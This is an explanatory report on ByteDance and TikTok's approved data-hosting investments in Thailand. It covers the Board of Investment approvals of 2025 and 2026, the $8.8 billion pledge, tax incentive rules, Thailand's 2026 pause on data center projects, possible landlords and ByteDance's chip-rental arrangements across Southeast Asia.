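# ByteDance and TikTok data-center investments in Thailand

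## What ByteDance and TikTok announced, and what Thailand approved

ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, owns the video app TikTok. The Thai government approved plans by TikTok companies to install servers in and around Bangkok, one worth 126.8 billion baht (about $3.8 billion) in January 2025 and another worth 842 billion baht (about $25 billion) in May 2026. In February 2025, TikTok also pledged to invest $8.8 billion in Thailand over five years. These figures partly overlap, and none of them measures money spent. The approvals and the pledge do not establish whether a facility is running or which chips ByteDance may lawfully use in it.

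Both approvals came from the Board of Investment (BOI), a Thai government agency that grants tax and other benefits, known as investment promotion, to projects it wants to encourage. A server is a computer that stores data or runs programs for other computers over a network, and a data center is a facility that supplies many servers with electricity, cooling and connections. The BOI classed TikTok's plan as data hosting, meaning the company installs servers to store and process data. Such a project does not have to include constructing a building.

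The announcements and approvals involve several companies in the ByteDance group. The BOI named TikTok Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company, in its English announcement of January 2025. TikTok System (Thailand) Co., Ltd. is behind the 842-billion-baht plan. BytePlus sells ByteDance's technology to other businesses. The Nation (2025), a Thai newspaper, described BytePlus as ByteDance's global enterprise services arm when CP LAND, a Thai property developer, became its partner.

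### October 2024 to January 2025

The first reported plan was BytePlus's, and it was unconfirmed. On 22 October 2024, w.media's *ByteDance's BytePlus Eyes Thailand for Data Center Expansion* (2024) reported that BytePlus was exploring a Thai data center for its cloud and artificial intelligence (AI) services, possibly as early as 2025. The trade publication DCD traced the story to the Bangkok Post, which had quoted one unnamed person familiar with the company's plans. CEO Insights Asia's *BytePlus Plans Data Center in Thailand for Cloud and AI Services* gives that person's remarks more fully. The source said that Thailand was part of the company's expansion in Southeast Asia and that the country's e-commerce market had great potential, particularly among big retail brands with many followers and firms that stream video online. BytePlus had recently appointed a Thai company, Light Up Total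 Solution, as exclusive dealer for products that included tools for selling goods during live video.

The source described a possibility, and the coverage gave no price or site. The business, BytePlus, also differed from what Thailand later approved. BytePlus serves outside customers, and the BOI did not mention it when it announced either TikTok approval.

Three weeks later, on 14 November 2024, Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, met TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, in Lima, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Minister of Foreign Affairs attended meetings* (2024), published by Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes this meeting and her meetings with Google and Microsoft executives the same day. The Google meeting covered a $1 billion investment in data centers and cloud services, and the Microsoft meeting covered possible further spending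 on cloud and AI infrastructure. The TikTok meeting covered small businesses, tourism, the creative industries and digital skills. The ministry recorded no TikTok data center plan, though the two sides may have discussed one privately.

The first formal step followed on 29 January 2025, when the Thailand Board of Investment (BOI) approved a 126.8-billion-baht investment in data hosting by TikTok Pte. Ltd. at its first board meeting of the year. The BOI announced the approval in *Thailand BOI Approves Investments Worth A Total of US$5 Billion* (2025), with operations expected to start in 2026. The investment made up about three-quarters of the total value the board approved that day.

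The Thailand Board of Investment's Thai-language release, *บอร์ดบีโอไอไฟเขียวลงทุน 1.7 แสนล้านบาท* (2025), gives more detail than the English one. It describes an investment of 126.79 billion baht in Bangkok and two neighboring provinces, Samut Prakan and Chachoengsao. The money would go into servers and other equipment, which TikTok would install in "high-performance" data centers to process large volumes of data. The Thai release identifies the investor only as a company within the TikTok Pte. Ltd. group, whereas the English release names TikTok Pte. Ltd. itself. Kaohoon International's *Thailand Greenlights TikTok Investment and AI Cloud Services Worth Over THB170 Billion* follows the Thai version and describes the investor as a subsidiary. It is therefore uncertain whether the same company won approval in 2025 and 2026.

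Press accounts soon described the server installation as a new building. The Nation's *BOI approves TikTok's $3.76 billion data centre investment* (2025) opens with TikTok "establishing a data centre in the country", although its next paragraph describes the company installing servers in data centers in the three provinces. DCD was more careful, noting that nobody had yet specified whether TikTok would own the buildings or lease space in them.

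### The pledge of February 2025

On 28 February 2025, Helena Lersch, TikTok's vice president of public policy, visited Prime Minister Paetongtarn in Bangkok. "We are here today to announce the $8.8 billion," Lersch told her, according to *TikTok to invest $8.8 billion in Thailand over five years* (2025), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post. The sum, about 300 billion baht, is the only headline figure that a named TikTok executive announced publicly.

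What the money was for is less clear, because the accounts of that day disagree:

- Thepgumpanat and Setboonsarng, in *Bytedance's TikTok to invest $8.8 billion in Thailand data centres, official says*, a Reuters dispatch, assigned the whole sum to data centers.
- The Edge Malaysia's *TikTok boosts Thai investment plans to US$8.8b* (2025) went further and wrote of AI data centers, while noting that Lersch had not elaborated on the details.
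- AFP's list, in The Jakarta Post, had training programs for businesses and creators, anti-fraud campaigns and a new data hosting service all inside the $8.8 billion.
- Paetongtarn wrote on X of a 300-billion-baht data hosting project, equating the project with the full pledge.
- A Thai state news agency text in Pattaya Mail's *Thailand welcomes TikTok's 300-billion-baht investment in digital infrastructure* divided the investment among data hosting, AI development and content production.

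If AFP's list is right, TikTok's $8.8 billion pledge covers more than data centers. Servers and related equipment probably make up most of the total, since training courses and public campaigns rarely cost billions, but the coverage includes no breakdown to confirm this.

The pledge also exceeded what the BOI had approved. In January 2025, a month before the pledge, the agency had approved 126.8 billion baht ($3.8 billion), well under half of the new total. The Nation's *TikTok pledges THB300-billion investment in Thailand* (2025) described the investment as already approved, but that is true only of the January portion. On the day of the announcement, neither Reuters nor AFP could tell whether the pledge included the January sum. ByteDance then confirmed to DCD that it did, so the $8.8 billion pledge added about $5 billion to the January plan.

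### The approval of May 2026

On 6 May 2026, the Thailand Board of Investment (BOI) approved six projects worth a combined 958 billion baht, of which TikTok's accounted for 842 billion, nearly nine-tenths. According to the BOI's *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges* (2026), the project by TikTok System (Thailand) would "install additional servers" and expand data storage and processing in Bangkok, Samut Prakan and Chachoengsao, the same three places as in January 2025. TikTok also committed to developing courses in digital literacy and e-commerce, which the BOI treated as additional to the core infrastructure investment and for which it gave no separate cost.

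The approval is more than six times the size of the one in January 2025. It also exceeds the combined value of all the data center and data hosting projects Thailand had approved over the preceding fifteen months. Xinhua's *Thailand pushes to fast-track digital infrastructure projects* (2026) gives the official total for those projects as 715.3 billion baht, with 27 projects worth 618.42 billion baht in 2025 and seven worth 96.88 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

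Two other data center projects won approval at the same meeting. Skyline Data Center and Cloud Services, part of the DAMAC Group from the United Arab Emirates, is to invest 46 billion baht in Chachoengsao for an IT load (the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead) of 200 megawatts. Bridge Data Centres, from Singapore, is to invest 24.6 billion baht in Chonburi for 134 megawatts. The Thailand Board of Investment gave no power figure, number of servers or starting date for TikTok's project, so it is hard to judge how much computing the 842 billion baht would buy.

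The BOI made the announcement. Its release and the report by the public broadcaster Thai PBS World both quote the agency's secretary general, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, but nobody from TikTok. In February 2025, by contrast, a TikTok executive had presented the figure in person.

### How the sums relate

Some reports put the May 2026 approval at $25 billion and others at $26 billion because they converted the same 842 billion baht at different exchange rates and rounded differently. The BOI used an estimated rate of 33 baht to the dollar, which gives $25.5 billion, and reported approximately $25 billion. *Tiktok to Invest USD 26.3B in Data Infrastructure in Thailand*, from Thailand's Public Relations Department, and *TikTok to invest over $26 billion in Thailand data infrastructure expansion*, from Khaosod English, both give $26.3 billion, which implies a rate of about 32. Bridge Data Centres'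 24.6 billion baht was likewise converted to $746 million in the BOI's release and $769 million in Khaosod English.

| Date | Step | Baht | Dollars as published | Baht per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | BOI approval | 126.79 billion | $3.76 billion (The Nation) | 33.7 |
| 28 February 2025 | TikTok pledge, including the January sum | about 300 billion | $8.8 billion (The Jakarta Post) | 34.1 |
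| 6 May 2026 | BOI approval | 842 billion | about $25 billion (Thailand Board of Investment) | 33 |
| 6 May 2026 | the same approval | 842.35 billion | $26.3 billion (Thailand's Public Relations Department) | 32.0 |

Neither the BOI's release nor any report of the approval specifies whether the 842 billion baht includes the earlier sums. The agency's wording suggests new money, since it described an expansion and "additional" servers, but a company could add servers under a larger budget that includes spending it had already planned. Thai PBS World called the plan a new project. Its report is weak evidence, though, because it also counted three other data center projects, two from the United Arab Emirates and one from the United States, while the BOI listed two, from the Emirates and Singapore.

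The link to the $8.8 billion pledge is just as uncertain. That pledge exceeded the first approval by about $5 billion, and the May 2026 plan could be a greatly enlarged version of this remainder or could be separate from it. Either way, adding all three headline figures would count the January 2025 money twice. Adding only the two approvals would require an assumption that neither the BOI nor ByteDance has confirmed.

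### Stated purposes, and where AI comes in

The official purpose of the servers has changed over time. In January 2025, the Thailand Board of Investment (BOI) described it narrowly, saying TikTok's data hosting was "to support the activities of affiliated companies". That wording implies that the servers are for ByteDance's own group, not outside customers. The BOI did not list the affiliates, so they may or may not include BytePlus, which is part of the group.

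A month later, the emphasis was on TikTok's users. Lersch spoke of infrastructure for domestic users, according to The Edge Malaysia, while The Nation reported that the facility would primarily serve TikTok's estimated 50 million Thai users and others in Southeast Asia. In The Thaiger's *Tiktok to invest 300bn baht in Thai tech hub development*, a government spokesman also described the aim as better data management for users in Thailand and the region. His account adds that more than three million accounts in Thailand used TikTok Shop, the app's shopping service, and that the company employed over 1,000 Thais. In May 2026, the BOI cited rising demand for digital services, and Thailand's Public Relations Department cited growing demand from users across the region. The May documents mention e-commerce only as a subject of the training courses.

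AI is much more prominent in coverage of the project than in official descriptions of it. The unnamed source of October 2024 gave AI services as a purpose, but for BytePlus. In January 2025 Narit said that the investments of TikTok and Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that won approval on the same day, would improve the country's "digital and AI infrastructure". That remark covered both companies, and AI cloud services are Siam AI's stated business. In the Thai release he also said that demand in Thailand and its neighbors was coming from the rapid growth of AI and from the storage and processing of large data sets. Paetongtarn welcomed the February 2025 pledge as an investment in digital infrastructure and AI development. The Edge Malaysia used the phrase "AI data centres" the same day, but without a supporting quotation from Lersch.

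The Thailand Board of Investment's May 2026 release uses the term "AI-driven digital infrastructure" to describe Thailand's role as a regional hub. The passage on TikTok's project mentions servers, storage and processing, but not AI or the chips inside the servers. Recommending videos, storing them and training large AI models all count as data processing but need very different hardware, and the type of chip matters greatly under US export controls.

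## What a Thai approval settles and what it leaves open

A BOI approval makes a project eligible for benefits, but it does not reserve electricity or water, and it does not replace permits from other agencies. The BOI's published conditions for data hosting also do not require an investor to spend the full amount stated in its application.

### How investment promotion works

The Thailand Board of Investment (BOI) sets out its approval procedure in *The Guide to the Board of Investment* (2025). A company applies online and meets a BOI officer to explain its project. If the investment exceeds 2 billion baht, as both of TikTok's projects do by a wide margin, the company must also submit a feasibility study, and the application goes to a subcommittee and then to the board. The BOI allows 90 working days for this evaluation once the documents are complete.

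The applicant has one month from receiving the board's decision to accept it, and can ask for three one-month extensions. It then has six months to apply for a promotion certificate, which specifies the project's conditions. The application must include a list of shareholders, an estimate of the project's utility and labor needs and, for foreign shareholders, proof that they have transferred investment funds. The BOI issues the certificate within ten working days of receiving complete documents.

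On this timetable, a company approved on 6 May 2026 could still have no certificate in early December, even if it had not asked for an extension. The BOI's announcement of TikTok's approval does not mention a certificate.

A promoted company can import machinery free of duty while it sets up the project. The income tax exemption becomes useful once the project earns a profit. BOI staff monitor progress, audit the start of operations and can withdraw some or all of the benefits. Under the guide, they can also extend the period for importing machinery four or more times and the deadline for starting operations two or more times, so a project can fall well behind schedule and keep its benefits.

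### Incentives for data hosting and data centers

The BOI's conditions for a data center concern the facility, which must have generators that can carry the full load, backup power and cooling, fire protection and round-the-clock security, and must be able to keep serving customers during maintenance. Data hosting has fewer conditions. The company must rent out servers and place them in at least two Thai data centers certified to ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard, but it does not have to own the data centers. It must also invest at least 5 billion baht, not counting land and working capital. TikTok's server customers are probably its own affiliates.

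Data hosting was a new category when TikTok won its first approval. The BOI added it on 28 June 2024, according to *Thailand Announces New Investment Incentives for Data Hosting* (2024), a note by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. At that time, every qualifying project could receive an eight-year corporate income tax exemption, up to a cap.

In May 2025 the board made the longest exemption harder to get. The Thailand Board of Investment's *Thailand BOI Approves Higher Tech, HRD Requirements for Data Center Investments* announced the change, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *Data Center Investments under Thailand's Updated Incentive Criteria* (2026) gives 1 July 2025 as the date from which it covered new applications. The current exemptions are:

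| Project | Eight-year exemption | Five-year exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Data hosting | Rental of advanced computing equipment, such as systems with graphics processing units (GPUs) | Other server rental |
| Data center | High efficiency, including in the use of power and water | Other data centers |

GPUs are chips that carry out many calculations at once, and they do much of the computing for training and running AI models. The length of TikTok's tax exemption could therefore be a clue to its hardware. The first project won approval before the change, so the original eight-year exemption probably applies whatever chips it uses. It is less clear which rules apply to the second, larger project. *Thailand's Data Centre Rush* (Durongkaveroj and Jatusripitak, 2026) reports that TikTok accounted for more than half of the data center investment for which companies sought promotion between 2024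 and March 2026. TikTok must therefore have applied for the larger project by March 2026, but possibly before July 2025. The BOI's announcement gives neither the application date nor the length of the exemption.

The 2025 change also requires applicants to submit a plan for local benefits, such as training, joint research, courses at Thai universities or support for small businesses, and to complete it before using the tax exemption. TikTok's promised courses match this requirement, although the BOI did not describe them as a condition of the approval.

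The BOI has tightened its criteria since then. The Nation Thailand's *BOI: India's 20-year 0% data centre tax cut will not dent Thai investment* dates one revision to late 2025 and lists hiring Thai staff among its requirements. In March 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins noted that data center projects now had to show measurable benefits for the local workforce, research and small firms. Voice TV's *บีโอไอขานรับระเบียบใหม่ Data Center เดินหน้าปรับเกณฑ์ คัดเข้มโครงการตอบโจทย์ประเทศ* (2026) reported that in August the BOI promised another review, to match the approach of a new national committee on data centers. The July 2025 rules covered only new applications. If the BOI treats later revisions the same way, TikTok's approved projects will keep their original terms.

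### Whether TikTok must spend the approved sum

The BOI's conditions for data hosting include the 5-billion-baht minimum but do not require a company to invest the whole approved amount. That minimum is about 0.6% of the 842 billion baht approved in May 2026. TikTok's certificates could contain stricter terms, because the BOI sets conditions for each project.

The tax rules give TikTok a reason to invest. The BOI limits the exemption to 100% of what it determines to be the project's investment. If TikTok spent 400 billion baht instead of 842 billion, its maximum exemption would probably fall to 400 billion. The published rules include no penalty for the shortfall, so the approved figure is best read as a planned budget.

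### From announcement to operation

A project can stop at any of four stages: announced, approved, under construction and operating. For data hosting, the third stage means installing servers. On the evidence available in late 2026, TikTok's two approved projects stand as follows:

| Stage | First project (approved January 2025) | Expansion (approved May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes | Yes |
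| Approved | Yes | Yes |
| Under construction or installation | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Operating | Expected in 2026, but unconfirmed | Unconfirmed, with no published start date |

Reports on Thai data centers published from September to November repeat TikTok's approved sums but do not show whether the service that the Thailand Board of Investment expected in 2026 has begun. It may have started without an announcement, since a company does not need a public launch for servers used by its own affiliates.

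The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reported that TikTok "invested" $24.61 billion in 2026. That figure is almost certainly the 842-billion-baht approval, converted at about 34 baht to the dollar, rather than money already spent. TikTok is very unlikely to have spent the entire budget within six months of approval.

According to the same dispatch, Thailand had 42 data centers as of February 2026, with 3,400 megawatts of IT load and about 750 billion baht in investment. These figures probably describe approved projects. In September, the state planning agency gathered information from 16 government agencies and counted only 35 data centers in operation, 11 of them with BOI promotion. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Setting Up Data Centers in Thailand* (2025) had found in November 2025 that most projects were still acquiring land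 or under construction.

The size of the sites also suggests that the 42 data centers include planned projects. They would average about 81 megawatts each, whereas the three that Bangkok's city government approved, which opened between 2022 and 2024, are each between 9 and 23 megawatts. BOI approvals had already reached about 1,365 megawatts by March 2025, and five more projects added 536 megawatts that May. The investment figures are also consistent with this. Tilleke & Gibbins put planned data center investment approved in 2025 at 746 billion baht, although other official totals for that year are lower. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline…* (2026) also treats the 750 billion baht as a pipeline of projects.

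### Whether ByteDance can pay

ByteDance can borrow enough to afford its Thai plans. In early September 2026 it was close to completing a $29.6 billion loan, according to Post Today's *ByteDance ปิดดีลเงินกู้เฉียด 3 หมื่นล้านดอลลาร์ ขยาย Data Center* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The company had sought $20 billion, but banks offered more than $30 billion. The loan was to run for three years, extendable to five, with interest initially set at 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark US rate. ByteDance had paid 0.85 points above the same benchmark on a $10.8 billion loan in 2024, so lenders now seemed to consider it a safer borrower.

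The banks and ByteDance had not signed the loan agreement when Post Today published its report on 3 September. The loan is slightly larger than the approved Thai expansion, but the report does not link any of it to Thailand. Bloomberg's sources described the loan's main purpose as general corporate funding, although the headline mentions data centers. ByteDance was also considering capital spending of up to $70 billion on data centers and other AI infrastructure in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount. Thailand has to compete with the company's other locations for that money.

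### The pause and the new requirements

Four months after approving TikTok's expansion, the Thai government tried to slow the industry down. A new data center policy board first met on 4 September 2026, under the finance minister who had chaired the BOI meeting in May. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026) reported that the board had ordered a pause on 49 projects under construction and 117 awaiting permission.

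The government probably did not order the 49 data center projects to pause. Danucha Pichayanan, who heads the state planning agency, told AFP that officials had asked the developers to consider a voluntary pause and that the government had no power to order a halt (EconoTimes, *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects*, 2026). The government has more leverage over projects that still need permits, because agencies can withhold the permits. Bangkok's city government, for example, put three applications on hold until the national rules were ready.

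Neither The Nation Thailand nor EconoTimes names the 49 projects, so it is unknown whether TikTok or any of its landlords is among them. TikTok's own project might not appear on such a list because it consists of installing servers. If a landlord paused its project, TikTok could still be delayed by a lack of space for its equipment.

On 27 October the committee announced minimum requirements for location, land use, fuel storage and water management, and an environmental code of practice. It will divide data centers into seven tiers by power demand. Danucha expected new applications to open in early 2027, after the criteria went to the cabinet. He said existing data centers would have one year to comply. If TikTok rents space in existing buildings, their operators will have to make any changes needed. If the expansion depends on buildings that still lack permission, it may have to wait for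 the new process.

The rules could change further. Durongkaveroj and Jatusripitak describe a draft bill in parliament that would require data center operators to obtain licenses and meet environmental standards. They warn that officials without the necessary expertise could use the new powers to delay projects, and that investors might then choose Malaysia or the Indonesian island of Batam.

### Power, water and foreign ownership

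At the meeting where it gave TikTok its second approval, the Thailand Board of Investment also discussed incoming projects' urgent power needs, particularly in eastern Thailand, and called for faster work on the national power plan. One of TikTok's three locations, Chachoengsao, is in eastern Thailand. Without a power figure for TikTok's expansion, outsiders cannot compare its demand with the local grid's capacity.

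The BOI also runs a scheme called FastPass that speeds up permits for selected projects and coordinates the agencies involved, including those responsible for power. In May 2026 it covered 25 projects worth a combined 223 billion baht, so it could not have included TikTok's 842-billion-baht expansion. Investors outside the scheme have to approach electricity utilities, water authorities and local building regulators separately. According to The Nation Thailand, this meant that no single body had a complete view of how much power and water a project would need.

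Thailand may also raise the cost of running a large site. Wallstreetcn's *泰国暂停49个数据中心项目建设，拟加强行业监管* (2026) reported in September that the government was considering higher electricity prices for large data center operators and closer review of projects in densely populated areas. A separate draft rule would require operators to reuse at least 80% of their cooling-tower wastewater each month. EconoTimes reported in early November that the data center board was due to consider the draft on 27 November.

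Possible limits on foreign ownership are a separate risk. In March 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the telecommunications regulator, the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission, was considering moving data center operators from a type 1 to a type 3 license. Foreigners must hold less than 50% of the shares in a type 3 licensee and may not control its policy, management or appointments. The regulator wanted the rules in place by the end of 2026 but still had to present a draft to its board and hold public hearings.

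The effect on TikTok depends on whom the rule covers. If it applied only to companies that run the buildings, it would affect any foreign-owned landlords TikTok has. If it also covered companies that operate servers in them, a ByteDance subsidiary with majority foreign ownership would not qualify. BOI promotion might not protect the subsidiary, because the agency's guide allows for foreign ownership limits in other laws.

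### Benefits and objections

Supporters of the investments point to capital, jobs and Thailand's position as a regional hub. Foreign companies applied to invest 1.37 trillion baht in the first half of 2026, 80% more than a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI boom drives 80% surge in Thailand investment bids*). Narit, the BOI's secretary general, expected approved projects to create more than 82,000 jobs, generate over 1.24 trillion baht in annual exports and use 386 billion baht of local materials a year. Those forecasts are not evidence of what TikTok's servers will contribute, because they cover every industry, including factories, which usually employ far more people than data centers.

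Durongkaveroj and Jatusripitak doubt that data centers will bring similar gains. They argue that few jobs remain once construction ends, mostly in operations, maintenance and technical support, and that the most specialized may go to foreign experts. Much of the domestic benefit goes to large Thai companies that control industrial land and energy supplies. Their objection may apply especially to TikTok's plan, because if TikTok spends most of the 842 billion baht on imported servers, Thai suppliers will receive only a small part of it.

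They want the government to make operators bear the environmental costs, help Thai firms supply electrical and cooling equipment, and train workers for technical jobs, but they do not conclude that Thailand should refuse the investment. The benefit plans the BOI requires already cover training and supply chains. But TikTok's courses are meant for entrepreneurs and the digital workforce, and would do little to prepare Thai workers to run a data center.

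People living near construction sites have raised more immediate concerns about water scarcity, pollution and a lack of transparency. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TikTok (part of ByteDance) لم ترد على* records companies' responses to these complaints. Microsoft and the Chinese company Beijing Hoyinn Technology responded, while Amazon and several others did not. TikTok told the organization that it had "limited capacity to respond to the allegations", which the page's Arabic title treats as no response. The page does not link TikTok to a particular site.

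## Who houses the servers and who owns the chips

TikTok will probably install its Thai servers in buildings that other companies own. It usually rents data center space, and its January 2025 approval was for installing servers in data centers in three provinces. But neither TikTok nor the BOI appears to have named a landlord, and the BOI has not disclosed whether the servers will contain the advanced AI chips that fall under US export controls.

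### Building, renting space or renting chips

A company that needs computing power can run its own data center. It can also use colocation, which means putting its own servers in another company's building and paying for space, power and cooling. A third option is compute rental, which means paying to use chips that another company has bought and installed.

| Arrangement | Who owns the building | Who owns the chips | Who uses the chips |
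|---|---|---|---|
| Own data center | ByteDance | ByteDance | ByteDance |
| Colocation | A landlord | ByteDance | ByteDance |
| Compute rental | The cloud provider or its landlord | The cloud provider | ByteDance |

Whether ByteDance owns or rents its chips matters for US export controls and for interpreting the Thai figures. If ByteDance rented chips in Thailand, the cloud provider would make the investment and could seek BOI promotion in its own name. Those chips would be in addition to any that TikTok buys under its two approvals.

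TikTok typically chooses colocation, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. In Norway, for example, it has servers in a data center owned by the operator Green Mountain. ByteDance uses about 20% of China's data center capacity and leases most of that from other operators, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). In Brazil, ByteDance was seeking developers for a possible second phase of its project at the port of Pecém, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026).

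Colocation is likely but unconfirmed. The January 2025 release from the Thailand Board of Investment is consistent with it, but the May 2026 release also mentions expanding "data storage and processing infrastructure", which could include a building. Since data hosting means renting out servers, a TikTok company would presumably own the hardware and rent it to its affiliates.

### Possible landlords and partners in Thailand

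Bridge Data Centres, the Singapore company that won approval on the same day as TikTok's expansion, is the most likely landlord for ByteDance's servers in Thailand, but the evidence is circumstantial. ByteDance is its main customer, according to The Next Web's *Bain Capital seeks buyer for stake in Bridge Data Centres*, which draws on a Reuters report with unnamed sources. Bridge has nine data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and India. Two are in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *Thailand approves $29bn in projects* (2026). ByteDance may well rent space in those two, but Bridge does not disclose its clients (Invezz, 2026).

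Bridge's newly approved 134-megawatt project seems less likely to house TikTok's servers than its existing sites, because it is in Chonburi, outside the three provinces that the BOI listed for those servers. Bridge's older connection to ByteDance has also weakened. In January 2025, Data Center Dynamics wrote that ByteDance's Chinese operations used Bridge facilities known locally as Chindata, but Bridge's owner, the private equity firm Bain Capital, has since sold Chindata to a Chinese consortium.

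Bridge may soon have new owners as well. Bain might sell about half of the company, and the bidders include South Korea's SK Telecom and the Singapore state investor GIC, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg story and summarized in w.media's *Korea's SK Telecom, Singapore's GIC among bidders* (2026). Bridge is large enough to be a major landlord. Its capacity across its markets passed one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) in 2026, according to a company press release in Thailand Business News, *Bridge Data Centres Appoints New Co-Chief Executive Officer* (2026).

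The case for Skyline, the DAMAC subsidiary, is even weaker. Its 200-megawatt data center will be in Chachoengsao, one of TikTok's three locations, and was approved on the same day as TikTok's expansion, but neither fact indicates a contract between them. The BOI board considers unrelated projects at each meeting, and the May 2026 batch also included a wind farm and a plastics recycling plant.

Siam AI, the Thai cloud company that won approval alongside TikTok in January 2025, could in principle rent chips to ByteDance. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, chose it as its first Thai cloud partner. But Siam AI's 3.25-billion-baht project is in Chonburi and Pathum Thani, not in TikTok's three locations, and the BOI treated it as a separate investment. There is no evidence that ByteDance is a customer.

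The Next Web's May 2026 article wrongly includes Siam AI among that month's approvals; the Thailand Board of Investment (BOI) listed Bridge instead. The article also reports that TikTok received a five-year tax exemption under Thailand's policy for bio-based and green industries. For data hosting, a five-year exemption would suggest ordinary servers rather than GPUs. But the article probably confused TikTok's benefits with those of bio-industrial estates, which the BOI announced in January 2025, so the reported exemption is not reliable evidence of TikTok's hardware.

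Companies rent out advanced chips in Thailand. DataSection, a Japanese cloud provider, plans to install 4,696 Nvidia B200 chips near Bangkok for a customer based in the United States, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. Nothing in the announcement connects the project to ByteDance.

TikTok may have a partner that has not been publicly named. Such partners are easy to miss. In Norway, ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Nscale, a British cloud company (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Nscale's customer was Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document identified Spring only as a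 significant customer.

Thai building permits may not help much in identifying TikTok's landlords either. Stan (2026) explains in *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running* that developers can get permits for data centers as warehouses, so a search of permit records could miss some of the buildings.

### What is known about Malaysia and the wider region

ByteDance's arrangements in Malaysia are better documented. In June 2024 the company announced plans for a 10 billion ringgit (about $2.1 billion) AI hub at MY06, a large data center owned by Bridge. This is colocation, and it shows that ByteDance can announce a multibillion-dollar project without owning the building.

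MY06 is only part of ByteDance's presence in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that ByteDance had committed to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, according to a Maybank Investment Bank note reported by TechNode Global. Oracle had committed to lease another 321 megawatts and was also building for ByteDance, though Maybank did not specify how much of that capacity ByteDance would use. Maybank thought ByteDance might be investing in Thailand partly to avoid depending too heavily on Malaysia.

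The best-known example of compute rental involves Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company founded in late 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, ByteDance planned to use the chips for AI research outside China and for customers around the world.

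The chips would come in 500 systems of 72 each, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Aolani would buy them from Aivres, a company that assembles servers with Nvidia chips. Aolani said on the record that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim to them. It had been leasing servers with H100s, an older Nvidia chip, to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025.

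It is unclear how many B200s Aolani has installed for ByteDance. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) has "deploys" in its headline, but the newspaper had described a plan. At the time, Aolani was operating about $100 million of hardware, so the deal would have required it to grow about 25-fold.

In September 2026, Aolani said in a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026), that it would deploy 22,000 GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. If the total is close to 48,000, Aolani's other deployments come to about 26,000 GPUs, fewer than the 36,000 reported for ByteDance alone. The ByteDance order may overlap with the new deployments, or it may have shrunk.

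Aolani also relies on other companies' buildings. In October it signed letters of intent for up to 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, due to start operating in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Aolani would supply the GPUs. In such a deal, one company can own the building, another can own the chips, and a third, such as ByteDance, can use the chips.

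ByteDance has also looked for chips in Indonesia, where the Wall Street Journal reported that it was in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s at a data center. More recently, the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes the story and labels it a rumor because the sources are unnamed. It places 6,000 of the leased chips in Indonesia, but those are for Tencent.

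In November 2025, the Financial Times cited two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Such training had increased since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia could previously sell to China. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* adds that Chinese companies typically rented data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese companies, which could mean colocation or compute rental. The account does not mention Thailand, so it is evidence that ByteDance trains models in the region, but not that it does or will do so on TikTok's Thai servers.

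### How many AI chips the Thai budget could buy

The Aolani deal gives a rough upper bound on the number of chips in the Thai expansion. It covers 36,000 B200s for $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the surrounding system. At that price, TikTok's approved budget of about $25 billion would buy about 360,000 chips.

Aolani plans more than 100 megawatts of capacity for its more than 48,000 GPUs, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 360,000 chips would need about 750 megawatts. It is unclear from the press release whether Aolani's capacity figure includes cooling, so the IT load could be lower.

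TikTok may get far fewer than 360,000 advanced chips. The Thailand Board of Investment did not name a chip type, and TikTok also needs storage, network equipment and ordinary servers to run its video service. If these took half of the budget, the rest would buy 180,000 B200s. If only a tenth of the budget went to AI systems, TikTok would get 36,000, the same number as in the Aolani deal.

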